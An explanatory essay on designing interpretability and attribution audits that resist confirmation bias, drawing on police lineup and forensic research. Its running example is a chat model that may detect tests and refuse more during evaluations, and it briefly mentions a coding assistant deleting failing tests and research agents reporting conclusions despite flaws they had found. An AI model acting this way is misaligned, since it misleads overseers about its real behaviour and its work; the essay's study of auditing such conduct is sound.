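# Designing attribution and interpretability audits that resist confirmation bias

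## What these audits decide and how they resemble a police lineup

An *attribution audit* investigates what caused an AI model to behave as it did. The cause may lie in the input, a component inside the model, the training examples, or an objective the model acquired during training. An *interpretability audit* investigates what some part of the model represents. In both, the investigator usually has an explanation in mind before collecting most of the evidence. Police officers who show a suspect to a witness are in the same position, as are forensic examiners who compare a suspect's fingerprint with one from a crime scene. Psychologists have studied eyewitness identification systematically since the 1970s and have tested remedies for its errors that AI auditors can borrow.

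An *attribution* is a claim that X caused Y, and it implies that Y would have been different, or less likely, without X. An auditor who says a bank's model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's postcode is attributing the decision to the input. An auditor who claims that a small group of internal units makes a translation model choose "he" for doctors is attributing the choice to a component. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a treaty and the auditor traces the mistake to a few web pages in the training set, the attribution is to training data. An auditor can also attribute behaviour to a hidden objective, which is harder to identify. For example, if a coding assistant deletes the tests that its program fails, the auditor might conclude that training left it with the aim of earning a passing mark, whether or not the program works.

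An interpretability claim has the form "this part of the model stands for that". The part is often a *feature*, a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that someone has given a meaning. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers, and the larger the combination, the more active the feature. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. The autoencoder doesn't label the directions, so a person or another model has to interpret them, typically after reading the texts on which each feature is most active. The interpreter's expectations can easily influence the label at this step.

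Suppose a team is studying a chat model that refuses more requests in its developer's safety tests than in ordinary use, even when the requests are much alike. The team uses a sparse autoencoder and finds a feature that is strongly active on many of the refused requests. One researcher reads some of the passages that activate it most and notices tidy formatting, made-up company names and scenarios in which everything depends on one decision. The researcher proposes that the feature represents "this text looks like a test". The team comes to believe this, and also that the feature makes the model refuse more often. The proposed meaning is an interpretability claim and the proposed effect on refusals is an attribution; either could be true without the other. If both are true, the refusal rate in tests overstates how cautious the model is with real users.

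### Confirmation bias, fraud and random error

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST), describes it as "the inclination to confirm a suspicion based on other grounds". The description comes from the report's account of a fingerprint misidentification after a terrorist bombing in Spain. An international review committee found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error. In the invented case, the researcher might read a borderline passage as test-like, record a passage that does not fit as noise, or search for more test-like passages that activate the feature and never look for ordinary ones that do.

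Unlike fraud, that account involves no lying. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, point out that an officer can steer a witness without meaning to. This matters because defences against dishonesty do little against honest error. Cross-examination, they argue, works well on witnesses who are trying to deceive but is largely useless on those who are sincerely mistaken. A rule requiring AI auditors to declare conflicts of interest would presumably have the same weakness.

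Random error, unlike confirmation bias, has no preferred direction. A tired reviewer's misreadings support the team's explanation about as often as they count against it, so their effect on the average shrinks as judgments accumulate. Confirmation bias pushes every judgment the same way. A hundred biased readings are therefore no nearer the truth than one, and their agreement makes the finding look sounder than it is. More data does not help unless the procedure for collecting it also changes.

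### The lineup and the forensic comparison

In a police lineup, officers place one *suspect*, who they think may be guilty, among several *fillers*, who they know are innocent. They ask the witness whether any of these people is the culprit, and the witness may choose nobody. Most US police forces now use photographs. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter in a manual for judges, the standard US photo array has six faces, while British lineups commonly have nine.

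Fillers protect an innocent suspect because a mistaken witness may pick one of them instead. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues, 2026) describes picking a filler as a relatively harmless error, since police know the filler is innocent and will make no arrest. Picking an innocent suspect is dangerous because it adds to the suspicion police already have.

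Filler choices also reveal mistakes in real cases, where nobody knows for certain who is guilty. Gary Wells, the psychologist who led the 1998 review, gave figures from 11 field studies in a 2017 talk covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*. Across 6,734 real lineups, witnesses chose the suspect in about 41%, nobody in 35% and a filler in 24%. So 37% of the witnesses who chose someone were demonstrably wrong. Some who chose the suspect were presumably wrong too, but the lineup results can't show which ones.

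Witnesses need the option to choose nobody because the police may have the wrong person, but they use it too little. In an experiment that Wells and colleagues describe, 200 people saw a staged crime and were then told that the culprit might or might not be in the lineup. Among those who saw a lineup with the culprit in it, 54% picked him and 21% picked nobody. The rest saw the same lineup with his photograph removed. If the 54% had all truly recognised him, about 75% of this second group (the 54% plus the 21%) should have picked nobody, but only 32% did. The others chose an innocent person, and the share choosing one particular innocent person rose from 13% to 38%. Wells and his co-authors explain the result by *relative judgment*, in which the witness picks whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit. An examiner who has to say which of six descriptions best fits a feature has the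 same problem, because one description will always fit best even if none fits well.

In an ordinary forensic comparison, the examiner receives one sample from the crime scene and one from a suspect, with no fillers, and judges whether they have the same source. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) describes the sequence that most fingerprint examiners learn. The examiner first checks whether the crime-scene print has enough detail, then compares it with the other print, and then reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. A second examiner verifies the decision, sometimes knowing what the first one concluded.

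In a *showup*, police present a single person to a witness and ask whether that is the culprit. The witness can guess what the police believe, and a mistaken yes looks the same as a correct one. Feature labelling often takes this form. The investigator proposes a label such as "this text looks like a test", then reads the passages that activate the feature and asks whether the label fits. It may well fit, but several other labels that nobody proposed may fit too.

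Adding alternatives helps, but it matters whether the team knows they are false. In an audit, the *suspected explanation* is the one the investigator believes and wants to test, here "this text looks like a test". A *filler* is an alternative the team knows to be false. "This text contains a numbered list" is a filler if the team has already checked that numbered lists don't activate the feature. A *rival explanation* is an alternative that may be true, such as "this text asks for dangerous information", which could also explain the refusals. An examiner who picks the numbered list has made an error, but one who picks dangerous information may have made either an error or a discovery, and the team can't tell which from the choice alone. Rivals belong in an audit, but if every alternative is a rival, the audit resembles a police lineup in which everyone is a suspect, and the team can't identify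 any choice as a definite error.

### The lineup as an experiment

Wells and colleagues base much of their advice on an analogy between a police lineup and an experiment, which they credit to a 1990 paper by Wells and Luus. The police start with the hypothesis that the suspect is the culprit. They gather materials (photographs), choose a design (who stands where), instruct the witness, run the procedure and record the answer. Then they revise their opinion of the hypothesis. On this view, a lineup can go wrong in the same ways as a psychology experiment, and the police can use the controls that psychologists already use.

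| Police lineup | Role in an experiment | AI audit | The invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who runs the lineup | Experimenter | Person or program that presents the evidence and the candidates | A team member who hands over the passages and the list of labels |
| Witness | Participant | *Examiner*: the person or model that judges which candidate the evidence supports | A reviewer, or a language model, that reads the passages |
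| Witness's memory of the culprit | Information that the test draws on | Evidence about the behaviour or component | Passages on which the feature is active or inactive |
| Suspect | Hypothesis under test | Suspected explanation | "This text looks like a test" |
| Filler | Control item | Explanation known to be false | "This text contains a numbered list" |
| Instructions | Protocol | Wording of the task, with permission to choose none | "One of these labels may describe the feature, or none may" |
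| Witness's choice | Data | Examiner's answer | One label, or none |

The faults that Wells and his co-authors list apply to these audits with little change. One is pressure to choose, which in the invented case would come from a prompt reading "Which of these labels explains the feature?" Another is leaking the hypothesis, which the team might have done by saving the passages in a file called "test detection". A third is selective recording, where police count an identification of the suspect as evidence but ignore a failure to identify anyone. The team would do the same if it reran an examiner model that answered "none" until it answered something else, then reported only the last run. The list also includes the lack of a control group, since police seldom find out whether people who never saw the crime can still pick out the suspect.

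The analogy has limits. Wells and his co-authors concede that an experimenter can recruit as many participants as the question needs, while police may have a single witness. AI auditors can also draw fresh passages and consult many examiners, but ten copies of one language model are closer to one witness questioned ten times than to ten witnesses. In other ways the auditor's job is harder than that of the police. An explanation, unlike a culprit, can be partly right. For example, the feature might respond to safety tests and also to exam questions in school textbooks. The auditor also has to establish that a filler explanation is false, while police can take fillers from a database of people who had nothing to do with the crime.

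An eyewitness relies on a fading memory, but an AI examiner, like a fingerprint examiner, can look at the evidence again. Findings about expectation and test design are therefore more relevant to AI audits than findings about how memories decay, which have little bearing on them. Quigley-McBride and Blackall consider the mental processes in eyewitness identification and fingerprint comparison remarkably similar, even though only the eyewitness works from memory.

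### Reforms since 1998

Police and courts largely ignored this research until DNA testing began to clear convicted people in the 1990s. Wells and colleagues collected the first 40 such cases in the United States and found that 36 involved a mistaken eyewitness. They were writing for the American Psychology-Law Society, which had asked for guidelines in 1996 and adopted their four recommendations in 1998. A 2020 update kept the four with small changes and added five more, listed in the society's press release (Newswise, 2020). The first four items below date from 1998.

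1. The person who runs the lineup should not know which member is the suspect.
2. The witness should hear that the culprit may be absent, and that the person running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
3. The suspect should not stand out from the fillers.
4. Police should record the witness's confidence at the time of the decision. Since 2020 this applies whether or not the witness picked the suspect.
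5. Police should interview the witness as soon as possible after the crime and record the interview on video.
6. Before placing anyone in a lineup, police should write down why they suspect that person.
7. Police should film the whole procedure, from the instructions to the statement of confidence.
8. Police should not repeat a lineup with the same witness and the same suspect.
9. Police should use a lineup in preference to a showup.

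A 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine, which the 1998 review describes, strongly supports the second item. When the experimenters led witnesses to expect the culprit in a lineup that did not include him, 78% picked someone. With a warning and an explicit "none" option, 33% did. When the culprit was present, 87% of the witnesses who received the warning still identified him, so the drop in mistaken picks did not come from a general reluctance to choose.

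The fourth item exists because confidence is easy to inflate afterwards. In another experiment by Wells, also covered by the Association for Psychological Science, the lineup did not contain the culprit, and some witnesses heard "Good, you identified the suspect" after choosing. Later, 45% of those witnesses recalled having been positive or nearly positive about their choice, compared with 11% of witnesses who heard nothing.

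At least one plausible safeguard failed when tested. Researchers once encouraged police to warn witnesses that the culprit's appearance might have changed since the crime. Quigley-McBride and Blackall recount that later work showed the warning made uncertain witnesses more willing to pick someone, which raised false identifications without raising correct ones. The 2020 recommendations omit the warning.

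Forensic laboratories came to reform later and with less research behind them. In 2009 the US National Research Council concluded that courts were admitting much forensic evidence without meaningful validation or known error rates. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a standard called *foundational validity*, which requires empirical studies showing that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels. For methods that rely on human judgment, PCAST wanted researchers to treat the examiner as a black box, give many examiners many comparisons and count the errors. Experience, professional consensus and an expert's own confidence could not substitute for that count. Fingerprint comparison met the standard, but bite-mark comparison fell far short, with false-positive rates typically above 10%.

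Quigley-McBride and Blackall think that fingerprint comparison was accepted too easily, on the basis of two studies. Published false-positive rates range from under 1% to more than 18%, depending on the conditions and materials. Their main objection is that fingerprint examiners share a sequence of steps but have no common rule for how much similarity makes a match, so an error rate measured in one group of examiners doesn't describe a procedure that another group could follow. Eyewitnesses make far more mistakes, but the lineup is a defined procedure, so researchers can measure the effect of changing one part of it. An AI team that reports how often its feature labels turn out to be right is open to the same objection unless it also specifies who chose the candidates, what the examiner saw and what counted as a match.

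## How the choice of candidate explanations biases a finding

An investigator can bias an audit in four ways: by testing only the favoured explanation, by testing several but leaving out the true one, by surrounding the favourite with alternatives too implausible for anyone to choose, or by reading ambiguous evidence in the favourite's favour even when the list is good. The first three call for a better list of candidates, because even a neutral examiner can't choose an explanation that nobody listed. A longer list won't fix the fourth problem if, for example, the examiner sees signs of a test in every passage.

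Audits also go wrong when the method is weak, meaning that it produces a convincing explanation whether or not the explanation is true. A neutral investigator using a weak method will reach wrong conclusions, and a biased one will easily get the answer they expect. It matters whether a team's problem is bias or a weak method, because hiding the expected answer from the investigator does not fix a method that produces convincing explanations from noise.

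### Testing only the favoured explanation

The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in 1960 with a guessing game. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples, to which he answered yes or no. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" and proposes 8-10-12 gets a yes. But the actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so the yes fits both rules. Only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1-2-10, would expose the mistake. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it. For the rest, the average was 0.24.

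In *Failing to Falsify*, which recounts Wason's results, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the game. They tested eleven set-ups, some of which used the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off, and allowed 45 turns per game. In every set-up, the model proposed more triples that agreed with its guess than triples that contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that sought contradiction more often tended to do better.

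The researchers then tried two instructions that help people. One was to propose a triple that was opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other was to look for two complementary rules at once. The instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% in the six set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, but the two-rule instruction lowered it from about 19% to 13% in the five without.

The game's yes-or-no answers are always correct, so a weak method can't explain these failures. Biased testing explains only some of them. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised success without leading the models to look for more contradicting evidence, which suggests that limited ability also contributed to the failures. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

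Testing examples that fit a guess can refute it when the truth is narrower than the guess, as Jhaveri and colleagues note. Suppose the feature in the invented case responds only to multiple-choice exams. Reading safety tests will reveal the error, because the feature will be inactive on most of them. If the feature instead responds to any neatly formatted text, safety tests will keep supporting the team's label, and only neatly formatted passages from ordinary documents will show the mistake. The team doesn't know in advance which kind of error it has made, so it needs both kinds of passages.

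A favoured explanation can get a perfect score even when a rival scores just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A tiny network has an input of 0 or 1 and two internal units, A and B, that each copy the input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. An auditor who suspects A can switch off B, see that the output still follows the input, and conclude that A produces the output. But switching off A would have supported B just as well. The test can't distinguish A from B, and an auditor who tests only A won't discover this.

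### Leaving the true explanation off the list

Comparing several candidate explanations doesn't help if the true one is missing. The size of the resulting error follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given evidence. Each explanation starts with a *prior*, its probability before the evidence. The auditor multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then divides each product by the sum of the products for all explanations. The result is the *posterior*, the explanation's probability after the evidence.

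Suppose the team lists two explanations for a feature's activity. A is "this text looks like a test", with a prior of 0.3, and B is "this text mentions a company", with a prior of 0.1. The remaining 0.6 belongs to unlisted explanations, including "this text asks for dangerous information". The evidence is the feature's activity on a new batch of passages.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Posterior if the list is treated as complete | Posterior if it is not |
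|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 92% | 28% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 8% | 2% |
| Unlisted | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | – | 70% |

If the team treats its list as complete, A's posterior is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.01), or about 92%. If it counts the unlisted explanations, the posterior is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.01 + 0.30), or about 28%. The team is right in both cases that A is twelve times as probable as B, but wrong to infer A's own probability from that ratio.

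The evidence in this example counts slightly against A, whose probability falls from 30% to 28%. On the shortened list, the same evidence looks like strong support for A, whose probability rises from 75% (its share of the two listed priors) to 92%. More evidence of the same kind makes the error worse. After three independent batches with the same probabilities, A's posterior is 99.5% on the shortened list but about 20% in the full calculation.

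The weak point of the full calculation is the 0.5 for the unlisted explanations, which the team has to guess because it is an average over ideas that nobody has written down. If the team guessed 0.05 instead, A's posterior would be 75%. But a team that treats its list as complete is also guessing, because it sets the probability of everything unlisted to zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report any restriction to a short list, so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding.

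Better arithmetic doesn't correct this bias. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), modern reasoning models compute exact posteriors when the problem determines the answer. Given only A and B, such a model would presumably make no arithmetic errors and still report 92%.

An omitted explanation is also hard for a reviewer to spot afterwards. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight AI agents work through 100 research tasks and catalogued their failures. One of the 45 kinds they list is committing to a narrow set of hypotheses at the start. They point out that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, its records contain nothing to compare with the first. This failure is a limitation of the investigator and can occur without any wish to protect a favourite hypothesis.

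### Surrounding the favourite with implausible alternatives

An examiner who guesses among six equally plausible labels will pick the suspected explanation one time in six. But if the other five include "this text is in Finnish" and "this text is a cake recipe", and the examiner knows that the passages are English requests to a chatbot, they can reject those two labels without reading any passages. If they can reject all five this way, they will pick the suspected explanation every time, whatever the evidence.

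In the calculation above, for example, if the evidence had a probability of 0.001 under B instead of 0.1, A's posterior on the short list would rise from 92% to 99.9%, even though A would explain the evidence no better.

Interpretability researchers more often compare a result with an alternative that is too easy to beat, such as random guessing, than write absurd labels on purpose. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is a harder comparison. It is also a null control, a candidate built to contain none of the claimed information.

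An early use of this comparison was *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. The researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Some methods passed because their maps changed with the weights. Others, such as guided backpropagation, kept outlining the object after the trained weights were gone. Their maps were therefore weak evidence of what the network had learned, but a viewer who expected it to rely on the object would easily have missed the problem. The experiment didn't measure viewers' expectations, however.

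*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the argument to newer methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. That correction removes the error, but it doesn't help when an effect is far larger than chance would produce and no larger than a random network would produce.

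The paper demonstrates the harder case with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers used 1,000 sentences from film reviews to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They did this for each layer of the trained model and for 100 copies with random weights. The probes did much better than random guessing on every layer of the trained model. But their results on these layers were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

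This is probably because words such as "dreadful" indicate the verdict on their own, and a random network preserves much of that information. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited the model with information that was already in the input.

Some findings held up under the harder comparison. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal representations of Pythia, a small language model. Predictions from the final layers were clearly better than those from a version with most of its weights randomised, although the representations of the place names before any processing already accounted for about 45% of the variation.

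Probes cannot have expectations, so the false findings come from a weak method rather than a biased examiner. An investigator who wants a positive result can still introduce bias by comparing the model only with guessing. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random language models. In the invented case, a feature's neat label is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the corresponding idea.

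### Reading ambiguous evidence in the favourite's favour

The fingerprint misidentification mentioned earlier shows how this happens among experts. In March 2004 Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings and sent an image of it to the FBI. The FBI's computer searched its database and returned 20 candidates. An examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners agreed, and an independent expert appointed by the court later agreed too. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its match and arrested Mayfield in May. Two weeks later the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released.

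*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Department of Justice, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that the two prints were unusually similar. After finding about ten points in common, the examiners reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print and began to see details in the unclear crime-scene print that his had suggested. They explained away an area that did not fit as the mark of a separate touch. The examiners did not know at first that Mayfield was a Muslim, but the review concluded that his religion probably contributed to their later failure to reconsider.

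Mayfield's case involved both a biased reading and a weak method. Searching a huge database is likely to turn up an innocent person with a very similar print, and the examiners had no fixed rule for how much similarity was enough. The true source was also missing from the list of 20 candidates, so even the best match on it had to be wrong.

Experiments have since tested whether context can change an expert's reading. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error and asked them to ignore that information. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

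The study had only five participants and no group that re-examined prints without a misleading story. Dror and Charlton (2006) added that comparison in *Why Experts Make Errors*, in which six examiners each looked again at eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. They reversed six of their 48 earlier decisions, four where the researchers had supplied misleading context and two where they had not. Some of the inconsistency therefore did not come from context, and the difference between four and two is too small to support a firm conclusion about the effect of context.

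The effect also appears in DNA analysis. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, sent DNA data from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who did know about it, had concluded that they could not exclude the suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four called the data inconclusive. The original analysts may also have had different training or laboratory rules, so knowledge of the case may not explain the whole disagreement. The 17 also disagreed with each other, though none of them knew the case, which shows that the method itself left room for opinion.

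These studies are small, but others had similar results. *Cognitive Bias Research in Forensic Science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2019) reviewed 29 studies from several forensic fields. Information about the suspect or the crime affected analysts' conclusions in nine of the 11 studies that examined it, and knowledge of an earlier decision affected them in all four studies that examined that.

### People who check a language model's answers

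AI auditors often have to judge whether an explanation written by a model is right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people in that position. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. They gave an initial answer with a probability, questioned a GPT-3.5 model, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

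The estimated probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The shift was about half as large when the model was wrong as when it was right, so the questioning helped them a little. But their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answer.

Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an unplanned analysis, these participants were more often right on the questions the model got wrong.

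In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Both groups grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

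Some of this movement is reasonable, because people who know little about Lojban should move towards a source that is usually right. Their growing confidence in wrong answers is harder to justify, because they had 20 minutes and a search engine to find the error. The experiments show that checkers give too much credit to the answer they are shown and that two checking procedures are weak, but they can't separate confirmation bias from general trust in machines.

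### Methods that contradict one another

When several methods give different explanations, an investigator can choose the most welcome one. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, document this risk in genomics, where researchers use neural networks to predict how DNA works and then ask which parts of a sequence the network relied on. With an AI model's help, they surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. In nearly half, they relied on visual inspection to judge whether the explanation was right, and in under 3% they tested it in a laboratory. Most reported one to three successful examples, typically without disclosing whether others had failed.

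Zhou and colleagues then tested five common methods on three DNA models that predict where five gene-controlling proteins attach to DNA. Each method scored how important every position in a sequence was to the prediction. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, but the best-matched pair of methods averaged only 0.37, and another pair averaged slightly below zero.

The researchers also compared the highlighted positions with known attachment sites in more than 88,000 labelled sequences. In one model reported in detail, all five methods did reasonably well on CTCF, a protein whose attachment sites share a long, clear DNA pattern. They did worse on MAX, which was also supposed to be easy. On SP1 and TBP, which favour regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, the methods almost never found the site. It was still easy to find individual sequences on which an explanation looked excellent,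 so two or three good pictures in a paper are very little evidence that a method works.

A method can miss the true site and still explain the model accurately. For example, a model could predict SP1 sites from the general mix of letters in the region, and an accurate explanation would then not highlight the site. Zhou and colleagues therefore also masked the positions that each method ranked highest. For SP1 and TBP, this barely changed the model's prediction, so the methods had not found a small set of positions that the model depended on.

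The benchmark is evidence of weak methods. The survey shows reporting habits that would allow bias, but it can't show what the researchers hoped to find or how many failures they left out. Auditors in the invented case have similar room for bias if several tools produce different explanations of why the model refused, and they decide which tool to trust after seeing the results.

### AI research agents

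Giving the investigation to an AI agent doesn't remove the problem. In the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues studied, agents left contrary evidence unaddressed in 61% and reasoned backwards from the conclusion they meant to draw in 39%. In 83%, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unrevised. An AI judge assigned these labels and agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, though the experts found failures of reasoning harder to label than failures that left a trace in a file.

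*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a similar pattern from more than 25,000 runs, with agents ignoring evidence in 68% of the records and revising a belief after a refutation in only 26%. These figures show that agents often fail to use evidence, but carelessness would produce much the same figures as attachment to a favoured explanation.

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the data in biology tasks so that the correct conclusion changed, but agents often gave the original answer anyway. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy by the usual measure but only 41% when answers had to follow from the evidence. Hiding gene names made the agents respond more to reversed evidence, which suggests that they had been relying on what they already knew. The usual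 scoring was also weak, because it rewarded answers that did not depend on the data.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system in which agents state how strongly they believe each hypothesis before testing it. No hypothesis that began above 0.7 was overturned. The agents may have disregarded unwelcome results, or their confident guesses may have been correct.

A hint from someone else can have a similar effect. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges often abandoned a correct verdict after reading a false note about the expected result, even when they had gathered decisive evidence against the note.

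In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) traced where such errors arise. They gave each agent a search tool and built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that it could not answer from memory. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, so susceptibility varies widely between current models.

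The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary documents because their searches were skewed towards the suggested answer. Qwen3-Next often had the contrary documents in its search results but did not open them. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them, but still gave the suggested answer in about 45% of the cases where it did. The GPT models' errors resemble testing only the favoured explanation, while MiniMax's resemble interpreting the evidence to support it.

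Xiao and Yu caution that the agents may simply have been deferring to the user, because hypotheses they proposed themselves did less harm. The keyword search tool also contributed to the GPT models' errors, because a query containing the suggested name returned documents about that name.

Instructing models to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis had mixed effects. It raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, although GLM-5 opened contrary documents barely more often than before. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of them, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

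## Choosing the explanation to test and the false ones beside it

The people who prepare a lineup choose the explanation to test and the false ones to list beside it, so the examiner doesn't have to think of alternatives. A poor choice of either can spoil the result before the examiner has read anything.

### When a lineup is warranted

Under one of the rules added in 2020, police should write down why they suspect someone before they put that person in a lineup. The rule is based on a standard called *evidence-based suspicion*, under which police need some evidence, apart from the witness's, that the person committed this crime. The standard can keep innocent people out of lineups, where a witness might misidentify them. It should also raise the share of guilty people among the suspects, which makes each identification more trustworthy (a later section gives the arithmetic).

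US law sets no such requirement. *Raising the Standard of Evidence for Initiating an Identification Procedure* (McCoy and Katzman, 2021) cites a survey in which 47% of officers said they would put someone in a lineup based only on a hunch. It also cites a study of lineups in Sacramento, where police had no other evidence against 164 of 348 suspects.

Training may not change this. Katzman and Kovera (2021), in *Evidence strength (insufficiently) affects police officers' decisions to place a suspect*, asked 279 officers to act as lead investigator in a hypothetical case. Stronger evidence made officers more willing to hold a lineup, but a majority would have held one with no evidence at all. Half the officers had first learned how the share of suspects who are guilty affects mistaken identifications, but this did not make them more sensitive to the strength of the evidence.

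McCoy and Katzman compare evidence-based suspicion with a stricter standard and a laxer one. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, has proposed the stricter one, which requires a "strong basis" for believing that the suspect committed the crime. The laxer one is "reasonable suspicion", which US police already need before they stop someone in the street. McCoy and Katzman prefer evidence-based suspicion, partly because of how police used reasonable suspicion in New York. Officers there justified stops by ticking boxes on a printed form, and about 2.4 million stops between 2009 and 2012 led to only 150,000 arrests. After a court ruling, the police department required reasons specific to the person. Reported stops fell from 685,000 in 2011 to 11,238 in 2018, and a much larger share of them turned up evidence.

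An audit form could fail in the same way if it accepted a reason such as "The feature has a recognisable theme", which would justify testing almost any label. Good reasons are specific to the suspected explanation and come from evidence that the examiner will not see.

In the invented case, the researcher came up with the label "this text looks like a test" while reading the passages that activate the feature most. That is a reasonable way to find a label, but those passages are weak evidence for it because the researcher chose it to fit them. An examiner who reads the same passages will probably agree that it fits. Suppose the team collects 100 requests from the safety tests and 100 from ordinary use, on the same topics, and finds the feature active on 70 of the test requests and 4 of the ordinary ones. That difference gives the team a reason to run a lineup. The team should record the result,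 the exact wording of the label and the passages it has already read, and give the examiner new passages.

A wrong label is less serious than a wrongful conviction, and software can run lineups with little effort, so a team may reasonably screen thousands of labels without prior evidence for each. It should then treat a label chosen in a lineup as a lead, not a finding.

### Rules for fillers

Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of bias in police lineups*, state the core rule that a police lineup should have one suspect, at least five fillers, and nothing that makes the suspect stand out. *Lineup Fairness*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, notes that the American Psychology-Law Society wanted an innocent suspect's risk of being picked to be below 10%, which implies at least nine fillers. With five, a witness who guesses has about a 17% chance of picking the suspect.

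Adding fillers to a lineup does not necessarily make witnesses more accurate. *A stronger memory for the perpetrator may attenuate effects* (2023) reports an experiment with 13,728 people that found no difference between lineups of three and six members. In an audit, auditors also have to check that each additional filler is false. Five sound fillers are therefore a sensible default, and better than nine that include four absurd ones.

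Fillers should fit what the investigators knew before the test. For police, this is the witness's description of the culprit. Steblay and Wells warn that the risk of a mistaken identification rises dramatically if an innocent suspect fits the description and the fillers do not. In an audit, fillers should fit whatever the team recorded about the feature before anyone proposed the label. In the invented case, the team recorded that the feature is active on English requests to a chatbot, usually a paragraph or longer, on many topics. The Finnish and cake-recipe labels from the previous section contradict that record.

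If the suspected explanation contradicts the activity log, the team should revise or drop it before holding a lineup. A police suspect who does not fit the description may still be the culprit, because witnesses misremember, but an activity log is much more reliable than a memory.

The candidates should also be alike in length, grammar and specificity. Suppose the suspected explanation reads "this text looks like a safety test, with invented company names and one high-stakes decision", and a filler reads "this text looks like a letter". An examiner could guess that the longer label is the real one because someone took more trouble over it.

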